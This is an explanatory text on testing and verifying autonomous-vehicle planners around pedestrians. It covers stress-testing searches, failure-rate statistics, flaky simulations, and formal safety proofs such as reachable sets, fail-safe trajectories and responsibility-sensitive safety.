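Once testers have pass criteria, scenarios and a simulated pedestrian, they can run tests to find ways the planner fails and to estimate how often it would fail in use. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats these as different tasks. They need different tests because a good search does most of its runs where the planner is weakest, and so produces far more failures than ordinary driving would.

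In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck system on a highway where another vehicle cuts in and the truck's sensors misjudge that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random sensor errors, the truck never crashed. A search algorithm then made it crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. Together, these results show that collisions are possible but rare under the sensor errors the team assumed.

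### Random sampling and Bayesian optimisation

The simplest search picks cases at random from the logical scenario and runs them. It is easy to set up, but it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later cases. If one case in 10,000 fails, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take one computer about nine months.

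Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next case. It needs a score for each run, such as the robustness value, not just a pass or fail. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes the steps. The tester runs a few initial cases and fits a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation of the simulator. The surrogate predicts a score for any untried case, with an uncertainty. An acquisition function combines the two to pick the next case. The simulator runs that case, and the tester refits the surrogate with the new result.

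Suppose a tester varies only the start delay and looks for the lowest robustness. The surrogate predicts +0.7 m for a delay of 2.4 s, with an uncertainty of 0.2 m, and +1.5 m for 4.8 s, with an uncertainty of 0.9 m. One common acquisition function subtracts twice the uncertainty from the prediction, which gives +0.3 m for 2.4 s and −0.3 m for 4.8 s. The next run therefore tries 4.8 s, despite its higher predicted robustness, because that prediction is much less certain. If that run scores +1.6 m, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search returns to delays near 2.4 s.

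Wang and colleagues used this method to find the riskiest arrival time for each COMMOTIONS pedestrian, though they note that a plain grid would also have worked for a single parameter. The method is more useful with several parameters, where a grid becomes too large.

The surrogate's main weakness is its assumption that similar cases have similar scores. A planner that switches abruptly from yielding to passing can have a narrow band of failures between two good results, and the surrogate may smooth it over. Chance also affects the results, since a single lucky run can make a poor search look good. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) reduced this risk by running each of the eight search algorithms it compared 20 times with different random seeds.

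### Adaptive stress testing at a crosswalk

In the examples so far, the tester fixes the parameters before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing instead lets the search program change the pedestrian's movement during the run. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, brought the method from aircraft collision avoidance to a simulated crosswalk. Their car drove at 40 km/h and reacted only to people already in the road. The search worked as follows:

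1. The program chooses the pedestrian's acceleration for the next time step, along with errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian, gives the car the distorted measurements and moves the car according to its response.
3. The program receives a penalty, which is larger the more unusual its choices were.
4. The steps repeat until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out. A run without a collision adds a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end.
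5. Over many runs, the program learns to cause a collision with the smallest total penalty.

The penalty for one time step is log(1 + M), where M is the distance, in standard deviations, between the program's choices and the expected behaviour. The pedestrian is expected to keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The penalty only roughly reflects how unlikely the choices are. One choice ten standard deviations from the expected one receives a penalty of 2.4, while four choices one standard deviation away receive a total of 2.8. Yet the single extreme choice is vastly less likely under the team's pedestrian model. Warner and colleagues avoid this problem by using the logarithm of the probability.

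Koren and colleagues compared tree search, which explores branching sequences of choices, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error.

| Start | Penalty, tree search | Penalty, neural network | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 71 | 62 | The pedestrian, who turned towards the car |
| One person, 4 m from the centre of the car's lane | 15 | 1.7 | The car, which ignored the person until they were in the road |
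| Two people, one from each side | 104 | 52 | The pedestrian |

The tree-search penalties exclude small sensor errors that the method couldn't reduce to zero. The second case is the most useful to a developer. Its penalty is tiny because the pedestrian does almost nothing unusual, and it suggests a specific repair, making the car monitor people approaching the kerb.

Koren and colleagues report that the neural network needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as the tree search. That figure depends on multiplying the tree search's average by 100 to allow for repeated runs, and even then the neural network needed 43% as many steps in the second case. In that case, a single tree search found a collision after 18,500 steps on average, while the neural network took 800,000 steps to converge.

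It was also easy to make the car crash. Koren and colleagues themselves call its driving model unsafe, and the standard version of that model crashed in 40.1% of random runs in Warner and colleagues' truck scenario. The truck experiment is therefore better evidence that adaptive stress testing works on a capable planner, although it involved no pedestrians. The program trained for 1,000 runs before the 300 that produced the 94.6% figure.

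Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing tended to settle on one pattern of sensor error and reuse it, so hundreds of collisions might lead to only a few repairs. They also tried repeatedly training a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and needed sensor errors that were more likely to occur. Each collision cost about 52 cents in computing, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing. A developer might reasonably use adaptive stress testing to check whether failures exist and the generative model to look for different kinds.

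### Generating realistic encounters in bulk

Researchers can build a library of dangerous encounters for testing many planners, instead of searching for one planner's failures. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, built one for cars turning right across a pedestrian's path. They began with 336 real encounters, recorded by drones, in which the time to collision (TTC) along the curved paths fell below 5 s. They used these to train two neural networks, one to move the car and one to move the pedestrian. They then trained the networks together in CARLA, with penalties for collisions and rewards for reaching their destinations.

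To measure accuracy, the team trained on 269 of the recorded encounters and compared predicted with actual paths in the other 67:

| Model | Average position error | Error at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues' networks | 0.072 m | 0.142 m |
| The same networks without practice in CARLA | 0.078 m | 0.156 m |
| Best reinforcement-learning model without joint training | 0.257 m | 0.505 m |
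| Discrete-choice pedestrian model | 0.821 m | 1.745 m |
| Social-force pedestrian model | 2.114 m | 4.298 m |

The networks were far more accurate than the older pedestrian models, but training in CARLA reduced their average error by only 6 mm. Nearly all their accuracy came from the recordings and the design of the networks.

The finished networks generated 198,157 encounters at two simulated intersections in about 812 hours of computing. The median minimum time to collision (TTC) was 2.01 s in both the recorded and the generated encounters. The team asked 51 people with a background in transport to rate the realism of 12 videos, and excluded seven whose ratings looked inattentive or biased. The other 44 gave real and generated encounters almost identical scores, while CARLA's default behaviour scored 1.6 points lower on a five-point scale. These ratings are good evidence that the generated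 movements look natural from above, though the videos covered only four scenarios.

The study used one of the team's networks, rather than a planner, to control the car whenever time to collision (TTC) fell below 5 s. To test a planner, a tester would have to put it in the network's place and run the encounters again. The library can't provide a failure rate because the team kept only encounters with a TTC below 5 s. The team also discarded encounters in which the pedestrian finished within 4 m of their starting point, which removes people who wait at the kerb or retreat to it. Each run ended at a collision, and the team kept only encounters with at least 100 recorded time steps (5 s), so the library leaves out collisions that happened sooner.

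### Keeping the search plausible

If a search treats every collision as a success, many of its results will be collisions that no planner could avoid. Koren and colleagues, for example, penalised a run without a collision by at least 10,000, while the collisions they reported had penalties of at most 161. Even a very strange collision would therefore score better than none. The penalty for unusual behaviour helps rank collisions but doesn't rule any out.

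A tester can set hard limits on the search by capping the pedestrian's speed and acceleration, limiting the sensor errors, requiring the pedestrian to be visible for a minimum time and rejecting cases in which the car couldn't have stopped. These limits should rule out, for example, a pedestrian stepping out 8 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used only starting situations from which safe driving was possible, so every collision they found was avoidable. They found serious defects in four open-source driving systems, including Apollo and Autoware, in cases involving conflicts between vehicles. They also argue that success in the most critical cases implies success in easier ones. That would save many runs, but relying on it is risky with pedestrians, because in the *AETHER* crossing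 tests a longer time margin didn't always make a collision less likely.

Limits can also reject cases in which the planner made a mistake. A slower car could have stopped within those 8 m, and the planner may have chosen to drive at 10 m/s beside a row of parked vans. Testers should keep the rejected cases and check whether the car should have approached more slowly.

### Sorting the failures

Even with limits, a collision in a simulator may not be the planner's fault. Here are four collisions with a car that was doing 10 m/s when the person stepped out:

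| Person steps out | What the log contains | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m ahead, in plain view | The planner first commands braking after 1.5 s | Planner |
| 20 m ahead, in plain view | The planner commands hard braking after 0.5 s, but the simulated car keeps its speed | Simulator, or its connection to the planner |
| 20 m ahead, in plain view | The person is missing from the object list until the car is 5 m away | Perception, or the simulated sensors |
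| 8 m ahead, from behind a van | The planner brakes fully after 0.5 s | Impossible at that speed, so check the approach |

The tester can first repeat the run and check the log for impossible values, such as a pedestrian who jumps a metre between time steps. The tester can then compare the planner's inputs with the actual simulated scene, and its commands with the car's motion. Running the case in a second simulator also helps. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search confined to one simulator may collect cases with unstable results. If two simulators give different results, one is probably wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both may simplify the brakes or tyres in the same way.

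Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on when the tester calculates the required braking. In the first row, the car can stop by braking at 2.5 m/s² when the person steps out. After 1.5 s without braking, it has 5 m left and needs 10 m/s², more than it can achieve. A rule based on the later figure would class the collision as unavoidable, even though the planner could have prevented it by braking earlier. Warner and colleagues classed four of their nine collisions as unavoidable because the required braking exceeded 7 m/s². On average it passed that limit only 0.23 s before impact, so earlier braking might have prevented some of the four.

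Koren and colleagues suggest limiting the search to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility. This would exclude the collisions in which pedestrians turned towards the car. But a planner should still brake for someone who behaves badly if there is time, so developers also need to check whether the car could have avoided the collision.

### What a clean set of tests says about the failure rate

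Finding no failures is also informative, provided that the tester chose the cases at random. Suppose the planner fails in a share p of encounters. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

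p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a planner completes n runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 7,200 clean runs, that limit is about 0.04%, or one in 2,400. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such test series would have contained a failure. A single failure in the 7,200 runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.07%. Repairing the planner doesn't bring the limit back to 0.04%, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

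In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) apply the same reasoning to miles driven on real roads. They state that it assumes the testing is representative and faults occur randomly and independently. Simulated pedestrian tests can easily violate both assumptions.

An upper limit on the failure rate estimated in simulation may not hold where pedestrians behave differently from the simulated ones. Suppose a planner hits 2% of pedestrians who run into the road and nobody else, and that one simulated pedestrian in 1,000 runs. The planner's failure rate in the simulator is 0.002%, and 7,200 random tests have an 87% chance of finding no failure. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.04%, which is correct for the simulated population. Outside a school where one pedestrian in ten runs, the same planner fails in 0.2% of encounters,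 almost five times that limit.

The rule of three requires independent random draws, and the 7,200 cases in the grid described earlier are not random. If a deterministic planner passes every one, its failure rate on the grid is exactly zero, but the rule cannot bound its failure rate between the grid points.

The grid's 7,200 cases provide far fewer than 7,200 separate pieces of evidence. With a perfect object list and a planner that treats all bodies alike, only 1,200 of the cases differ, and only 270 of those put the car on course to hit someone. Even if those 270 were random and independent, passing all of them would only bound the failure rate in such conflicts at about 1.1%. Many of them are also close together on the grid. A planner that handles a start delay of 2.0 s will often handle 2.5 s for the same reason, so the second pass adds less evidence.

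Reusing simulated pedestrians causes the same problem. If 7,200 runs consist of 72 encounters with each of 100 simulated individuals, and the outcome depends entirely on the individual, the tester has only 100 independent results and the limit is 3%. The correct limit usually lies between 0.04% and 3%, depending on how strongly the individual affects the outcome.

### Testing risky cases more often

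Plain random sampling wastes most of its runs on easy encounters. Importance sampling runs risky cases more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the case in real use / probability of the case in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 dashes into the road, and the planner hits 5% of those who do. In 10,000 ordinary random runs, a tester would expect ten dashes and half a collision, and would probably see none. The tester instead runs 5,000 dashes and 5,000 ordinary encounters. A dash then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and an ordinary encounter has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. If 250 of the dashes end in a collision and every ordinary encounter passes, the estimate is

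250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.005%

or one collision in 20,000 encounters. Ordinary random sampling would need about 5 million runs to produce 250 such collisions.

The estimate is precise for dashes but much less precise overall. One collision among the ordinary encounters would add 1.998 to the sum and raise the estimate from 0.005% to 0.025%. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary runs without a collision are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06% in such encounters, twelve times the estimate. The tester should report this upper limit alongside the estimate, or run more ordinary encounters.

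*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, describes how a few enormous weights can dominate the result if the test rarely includes a kind of failure that matters in real use. Missing that kind of failure completely can be worse, because nothing in the result looks wrong. In an artificial example with three separate failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a standard method could overlook the third region and give a biased failure probability. A tester who concentrates on running children could likewise miss failures involving wheelchair users hidden behind parked cars.

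The correction also depends on exposure, meaning how often each case occurs in real use. If four pedestrians in 1,000 dash out, rather than the one assumed, the true collision rate is 0.02%, four times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

Exposure can be very uncertain. Suppose the figure of one in 1,000 came from three dashes in 3,000 recorded encounters. The 95% confidence interval for the share of dashes runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. The estimated collision rate could then be anywhere from one in 100,000 encounters to one in 7,000, before allowing for any error in the simulator. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) recommends using a model to find which inputs affect the accident rate most, and which are hard to measure because the events are rare. In this example, more street recordings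 would improve the estimate far more than another million simulated dashes.

### When the same test gives different results

The same simulated test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Software engineers call such a test flaky. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated benchmark scenarios in CARLA without changing the scenario or the driving system, and 43.6% of the scenarios gave inconsistent results. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator without pedestrians, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios did. The two experiments used different driving systems and scenarios, so the gap may not be due to the simulators alone.

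Some randomness is deliberate, such as variation in when a pedestrian steps out. A tester can reproduce it by saving the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. Unintended randomness is harder to control and can arise when a computer performs parallel calculations in a different order from one run to the next.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated CARLA scenarios with cars and pedestrians and found that positions deviated by up to 59 cm from their average. This is enough to change a verdict. The car in the earlier example, which stopped with a robustness of +0.08 m, would fail if it stopped 10 cm closer to the person. The variation fell to 1 cm or less when the team kept the computer's load at or below 75% and stopped each run at the first collision.

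The same simulated scenario can end in a collision in one run and not in another, even if the planner is consistent. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware give the same output for the same input. But in a full simulation, messages from the other modules arrive at slightly different times, so the planner receives different inputs. Of 6,158 scenarios, 187 changed between collision and no collision when the team repeated them. In one example, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs.

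A single run of that scenario has an 80% chance of passing, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating a failed test until it passes is especially misleading, because this scenario would pass at least once in three attempts 99% of the time. The tester should record the share of runs that fail and be cautious about small differences. If an old version fails 4 of 20 runs and a new one fails 1 of 20, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the versions were equally good.

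The repeats also have to be independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes random variation from variation caused by something left over from an earlier run. Restarting the simulator in the same state each time removes the second kind. Even then, 20 repeats of one crossing are evidence only about that crossing.

### Regression suites and held-out tests

Every change to a planner can bring back an old failure or cause a new one, so developers keep a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that they run after each change. For pedestrian encounters, the suite should include earlier failures and cases that the planner only just passed. It should also include pedestrians who stay at the kerb, because a fix that prevents a collision may also make the planner brake needlessly.

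*SensoDat* (2024) notes that flaky tests can block a software release without revealing any fault in the driving system. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky and discarded them. Discarding them kept the research data clean, but a developer should be more reluctant to do so, because a crossing that only sometimes ends in a collision may be one where the planner has almost no safety margin.

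Huai and colleagues offer a better way to preserve these failures. They record the messages the planner receives during a full simulation, then feed them to the planner by itself. Their extracted tests consistently reproduced the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions and reduced the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. Because the recorded inputs don't change in response to the planner, the tests can show only whether a new version repeats the old decision. If it makes a different one, a new closed-loop run is needed to see whether the car avoids the person.

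A test suite that developers use every day gradually stops measuring how good the planner is. Suppose a planner fails 50 of 1,000 crossings and the developers adjust it until all 1,000 pass. We can't tell from the perfect score whether they fixed the underlying problem or fitted the planner to those particular start delays and walking speeds.

Held-out tests are cases that developers don't see or use while changing the planner. They need to differ substantially from the development cases, because moving a pedestrian's start time by 0.1 s barely changes what is tested. It is better to hold out whole streets, recordings or simulated individuals. Once developers have studied and repaired a held-out failure, that case belongs in the regression suite and they need a new held-out case to replace it.

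Choosing between planner versions by their results on a held-out set also uses up that set, even if nobody looks at individual cases. Suppose 20 versions each fail 1% of encounters, and a developer tests all of them on 300 independent held-out cases. Any one version has only a 5% chance of having no failures, but if the versions' results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have none. If the developer releases that version and uses the rule of three to claim that its failure rate is below 1%, the claim is unsupported because the version was chosen for a lucky result. Testing it on another 300 unseen cases would correct this.

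Pu and colleagues' accuracy figures may have a milder form of this problem. They compared eight ways of weighting the rewards during training, and the errors they list for the best method are the same 0.072 m and 0.142 m that they report for the 67 held-out encounters. If they used those encounters to choose the method, its errors on new ones could be somewhat larger.

New test cases from the same scenario generator are easy to produce, but they use the same pedestrian model. A planner can learn to exploit that model, for example by relying on simulated pedestrians to step back whenever the car keeps moving. Developers can check for this by reserving a second, independently built pedestrian model for the final tests.

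## Proving that a planned trajectory is safe under stated assumptions

A simulated run tests a planner against one person's exact movements, so even 7,200 clean runs leave gaps between the walking speeds and start delays that the tester chose. A proof can close those gaps. If someone standing 1.5 m from the car's path never moves faster than 1.4 m/s, they need at least 1.07 s to reach it. A car that has completely passed them by then will not hit them, however they move within that limit.

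A safety proof that assumes pedestrians only walk doesn't cover someone who runs, so its value depends on how often real pedestrians stay within its assumptions.

### Every place a person could reach

Set-based prediction uses assumed limits on a pedestrian's movement to calculate the area the pedestrian could occupy. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, assumes by default that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 m/s² and moves no faster than 2 m/s. The reachable set calculated from these limits contains every position and speed the pedestrian could have at a given time.

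The acceleration limit a confines someone moving at velocity v₀ to a circle after t seconds:

centre = present position + v₀ × t, radius = ½ × a × t²

After 2 s, a person walking at 1.4 m/s must be within 1.2 m of a point 2.8 m ahead. This radius is 0.3 m after 1 s and 2.7 m after 3 s. The limit on the person's speed gives a second area, and the program keeps the overlap. It also allows for measurement errors and the width of the person's body.

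The predicted area must include every place the person could reach. It may also include places they couldn't, since a trajectory that avoids a larger area also avoids the true one. The program computes this area for whole intervals of time, such as 0.9 to 1.0 s, because a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in that tenth of a second and could hit someone between checks made at single instants. A planned trajectory passes if the area the car covers never overlaps the area the person might occupy in the same interval.

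Without further assumptions, these areas would soon cover the road beside any busy pavement. Koschi and colleagues therefore assume that people on the pavement stay out of the road except at crossings where they have priority. The program drops this assumption for anyone who can no longer stop before the kerb when slowing at 0.6 m/s². Stopping at that rate from a normal walking speed takes 1.6 m. In one recorded case, the program first predicted that a pedestrian who had just stepped off the kerb would stop in the road. Half a second later, after the pedestrian took another step, it predicted that they would cross. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the web page for the team's prediction tool, each dropped assumption enlarges the predicted area and leaves the car less room to drive.

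The team checked the acceleration and speed limits against recordings of 11 pedestrians filmed from a moving car and 389 on a Zurich street. The predicted area always contained the real person. This is encouraging, but the 11 were all walking, and the team allowed for errors of up to 1.5 m/s in their measured speed, a margin wide enough to hide a limit that is too tight.

### Keeping a stop in reserve

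Because the areas grow so quickly, few long plans would pass the check. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff verify only the part of the plan that the car is about to drive and an emergency manoeuvre that could follow it. The planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what people will probably do. A separate program finds the last moment at which the car could abandon this trajectory and still avoid everyone's predicted areas. From that moment, it plans the emergency manoeuvre, called a fail-safe trajectory, which ends in a safe state such as a standstill. The car may follow the proposed trajectory only if the program finds both a safe initial part and a fail-safe trajectory.

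Suppose a person could be anywhere in the lane 20 m or more ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 9.1 m to stop, so it can continue at that speed for 1.3 s before it has to begin the stop. If a new plan passes the check in that time, the car follows the new plan. Otherwise, it carries out the stop it has already planned.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle it is following a plan that ends safely, so it can either switch to another such plan or finish the old one. Batkovic and colleagues left this fallback to a separate emergency layer.

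This kind of safety check also works with any planner. Pek and Althoff gave a test car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and the fail-safe trajectory still stopped the car in front of a foam vehicle. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions made by a large language model.

In another experiment, Pek and Althoff placed a foam pedestrian beside the lane and simulated it crossing at 1.5 m/s, timing its entry so that the car had to swerve. The car moved into the next lane at about 44 km/h, passed the dummy and stopped. The car stayed safe in all 127 driving experiments, but the simulated pedestrian always moved in ways the prediction allowed. These runs are therefore good evidence that a real car can follow the emergency manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence about whether real people stay within the predicted limits.

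To see how often the check would interrupt ordinary driving, the team ran it on recordings of four human-driven trips near Munich. On the trip with the most interruptions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) found no new safe plan. About half of these interruptions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. Only about three involved a pedestrian, so the low interruption rate may not hold on a street full of people.

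### When a car can neither stop nor clear the spot

The person in the earlier example is 1.5 m from the car's path and may step out at 1.4 m/s, which would put them in the path after 1.07 s. At 30 km/h, the 4.5 m long car travels 8.9 m in that time. It can get completely past them first only if its front is no more than 4.4 m away when they start moving, and it can stop short of them only if its front is at least 9.1 m away. If the distance is between 4.4 m and 9.1 m, the car can neither pass nor stop in time.

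| Speed | Clears the spot if its front is | Stops in time if its front is | Length of the range between | Speed when the person arrives, if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Within 4.4 m | At least 9.1 m away | 4.7 m | 16 km/h |
| 20 km/h | Within 1.5 m | At least 5.0 m away | 3.5 m | 6 km/h |
| 14 km/h | At least 0.2 m past | At least 3.1 m away | 3.4 m | 0 km/h |
| 10 km/h | At least 1.5 m past | At least 1.9 m away | 3.5 m | 0 km/h |

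Slowing down shrinks the range at first, but below about 14 km/h the range grows again because the car takes longer to get past. Moving over helps more. At 30 km/h the range disappears once the clearance reaches 2.3 m, though many streets don't have that much room.

If the car keeps its speed, most of these contacts are with its side, because the front has already passed. The earlier formula for passing someone at the kerb counted only frontal collisions, so it allowed 29 km/h at this clearance. Walking into the side of a car is usually less dangerous than being hit by the front, but a proof of no contact has to rule out both.

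One way for a developer to get a guarantee here is to assume that the person won't step out, or won't do so quickly. Under Koschi and colleagues' acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s², someone starting from rest needs 2.2 s to cover 1.5 m, and a car at 30 km/h can always either stop or clear the spot. But at that rate a person takes 2.3 s to reach normal walking speed, and people can set off much faster. With a limit of 2 m/s², there is again a range of distances, from 5.7 to 9.1 m, at which the car can do neither.

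The other way is to guarantee less. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, distinguish legal safety, meaning that the car doesn't cause an accident, from passive safety, meaning that it is stationary if a collision happens. In the example, a car travelling at no more than 14 km/h can remain passively safe wherever it is when the pedestrian sets off, although the pedestrian may still walk into the stopped car.

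Koschi and Althoff tested passive safety in a parking lot, with a car driving at 7 km/h and pedestrians assumed to accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The car stopped for a person in its way and set off again once the person had left. Driving that slowly is fine in a parking lot but would cause long queues on a city street.

Legal safety allows much higher speeds. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines legal safety as never causing an accident while others do anything the traffic rules permit. The guarantee may therefore still hold when the car hits somebody who stepped out illegally. A developer who reports such a proof should state this plainly, because most readers will take "provably safe" to mean that nobody gets hurt.

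### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a framework from the driving-technology company Mobileye, is also built around responsibility. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) observes that absolute safety is impossible, since a car boxed in by others can't stop them from hitting it. Human drivers instead take "reasonable" care, a legal idea that RSS tries to turn into formulas.

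For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2b_f)

where v is the following car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time and b the braking it guarantees afterwards. The front car's speed is v_f, and b_f is the hardest braking it is assumed capable of. If the distance falls below d, the following car must brake by at least b once the response time has passed. An inductive proof then shows that it never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f.

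Setting v_f to zero gives the distance for a person standing in the lane. At 30 km/h, with the usual reaction and braking figures, that distance is 10.6 m. This is 1.5 m longer than the ordinary stopping distance of 9.1 m because it allows for the car accelerating at 2 m/s² during the response time.

The 2017 paper acknowledges that its proof depends on these numbers. If b_f were unlimited, the proof would hold however hard the front car braked, but the following car would have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary. The paper recommends that regulators choose the values. Pek and Althoff object that RSS can't give strong guarantees because it relies on other people following common-sense rules. Their own method also relies on traffic rules, though it adjusts when it detects a violation, so the two methods differ less than the objection suggests.

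### Barrier functions and sampled pedestrians

A control barrier function limits the car's acceleration from moment to moment. The designer defines a safety margin h, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary, and allows only accelerations for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The margin can shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The constant α sets how late the car may start braking.

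For someone standing in the lane, h could be their distance from the car minus the distance the car needs to stop when braking at 7 m/s², ignoring reaction time. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 7.1 m to stop. If α is 1 per second and the person is 20 m away, h is 12.9 m and the car may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 12 m and the same speed, h is 4.9 m and the car must brake at 3.6 m/s² or more. As h approaches zero, the required braking approaches 7 m/s².

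*Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies the method to connected cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights. The unsafe area around an unexpected pedestrian depends on the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the distance between them and the direction the pedestrian is facing. The car's controller makes the smallest change to its intended motion that keeps it outside this area. The other cars then replan, because one car's emergency manoeuvre could put it in another's way. The paper tests this in simulation. A barrier function can't help if h is already negative when the pedestrian first appears, which is again the problem of a car that can neither stop nor get clear in time.

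*Scenario-Optimization-Based Velocity Planning of Autonomous Vehicles for Interacting With Pedestrians* (Jekl, Dabčević and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample of pedestrian accelerations instead of the worst case. A program supervising a learned speed planner draws these accelerations from a statistical distribution, then chooses the vehicle acceleration closest to the planner's proposal that avoids a collision in every sampled case.

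The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and covers a single planning step. When the program chooses only one number, such as the car's acceleration, the rule of three applies, so 300 samples give 95% confidence that no more than 1% of movements from the same distribution would break the constraint.

### Imagined pedestrians behind parked cars

To account for pedestrians the car cannot see, Koschi and Althoff place phantom pedestrians wherever a walkway meets the edge of the car's view. Each phantom could be moving in any direction at up to 2 m/s, and the program predicts the area it could reach, as it would for a visible person. If the car can stop before reaching any of these areas, it is also safe from any real pedestrian who emerges from one of those places and moves no faster than 2 m/s.

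The experiments don't show how a car would behave beside a row of parked vans that could hide a pedestrian. The simulated intersection with blocked views had map layers for vehicles and bicycles but none for pedestrians. On public roads, the team treated the car's view as an unobstructed rectangle, 100 m by 60 m.

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) studied the parked-vehicle case in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*. They assume that any hidden space large enough for a person contains one who is about to cross, possibly a child, and derive a speed limit from the space's position, the assumed walking speed, and the car's reaction time and braking. Even without worst-case values, the car had to slow down dramatically. Their limit covers only frontal collisions, so guaranteeing no contact at all would require an even lower one.

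Graubohm and colleagues point out that young children can run at 10 km/h, twice the pedestrian speed used in standard tests. If a child running at that speed comes into view 2 m from the car's path, the kerb formula limits the car to 11 km/h.

They also find the RSS publications contradictory on this point. The publications describe slowing for a possible person behind every obstruction as too defensive. Yet the car avoids responsibility only if it stops accelerating as soon as the person is visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the person's. If someone appears 1.5 m from the car's path and walks at 1.4 m/s, the car must travel less than 1.5 m before contact. With the usual reaction time and braking, that limits its speed when the person appears to about 8 km/h.

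Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't settle these assumptions alone, because each choice determines how much risk pedestrians bear. That seems right, since even a seemingly technical setting, such as a 5 km/h limit on the assumed speed of imagined children, determines which children the car is prepared to stop for.

### Cars that freeze in crowds

If people are standing along the kerb half a metre from the car's path, any of them could step into it within 0.36 s, before the car has begun to brake. The car then cannot guarantee even that it will be stationary when contact occurs, at any speed above zero. A car that makes no assumption about what these people will do has to wait until they leave, which could take hours on a shopping street.

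*Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a 2020 statement from the Technical University of Munich, reports that the team's safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulations based on real traffic. The car can keep moving largely because the module assumes that road users obey traffic rules.

Other researchers try to shrink the predicted areas using evidence about how people behave. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a zebra crossing where an oversized prediction for one pedestrian holds up two automated cars. Its method uses recorded trajectories to predict a smaller area for the pedestrian's current type of behaviour. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) uses the motion the car has observed so far and needs no earlier recordings.

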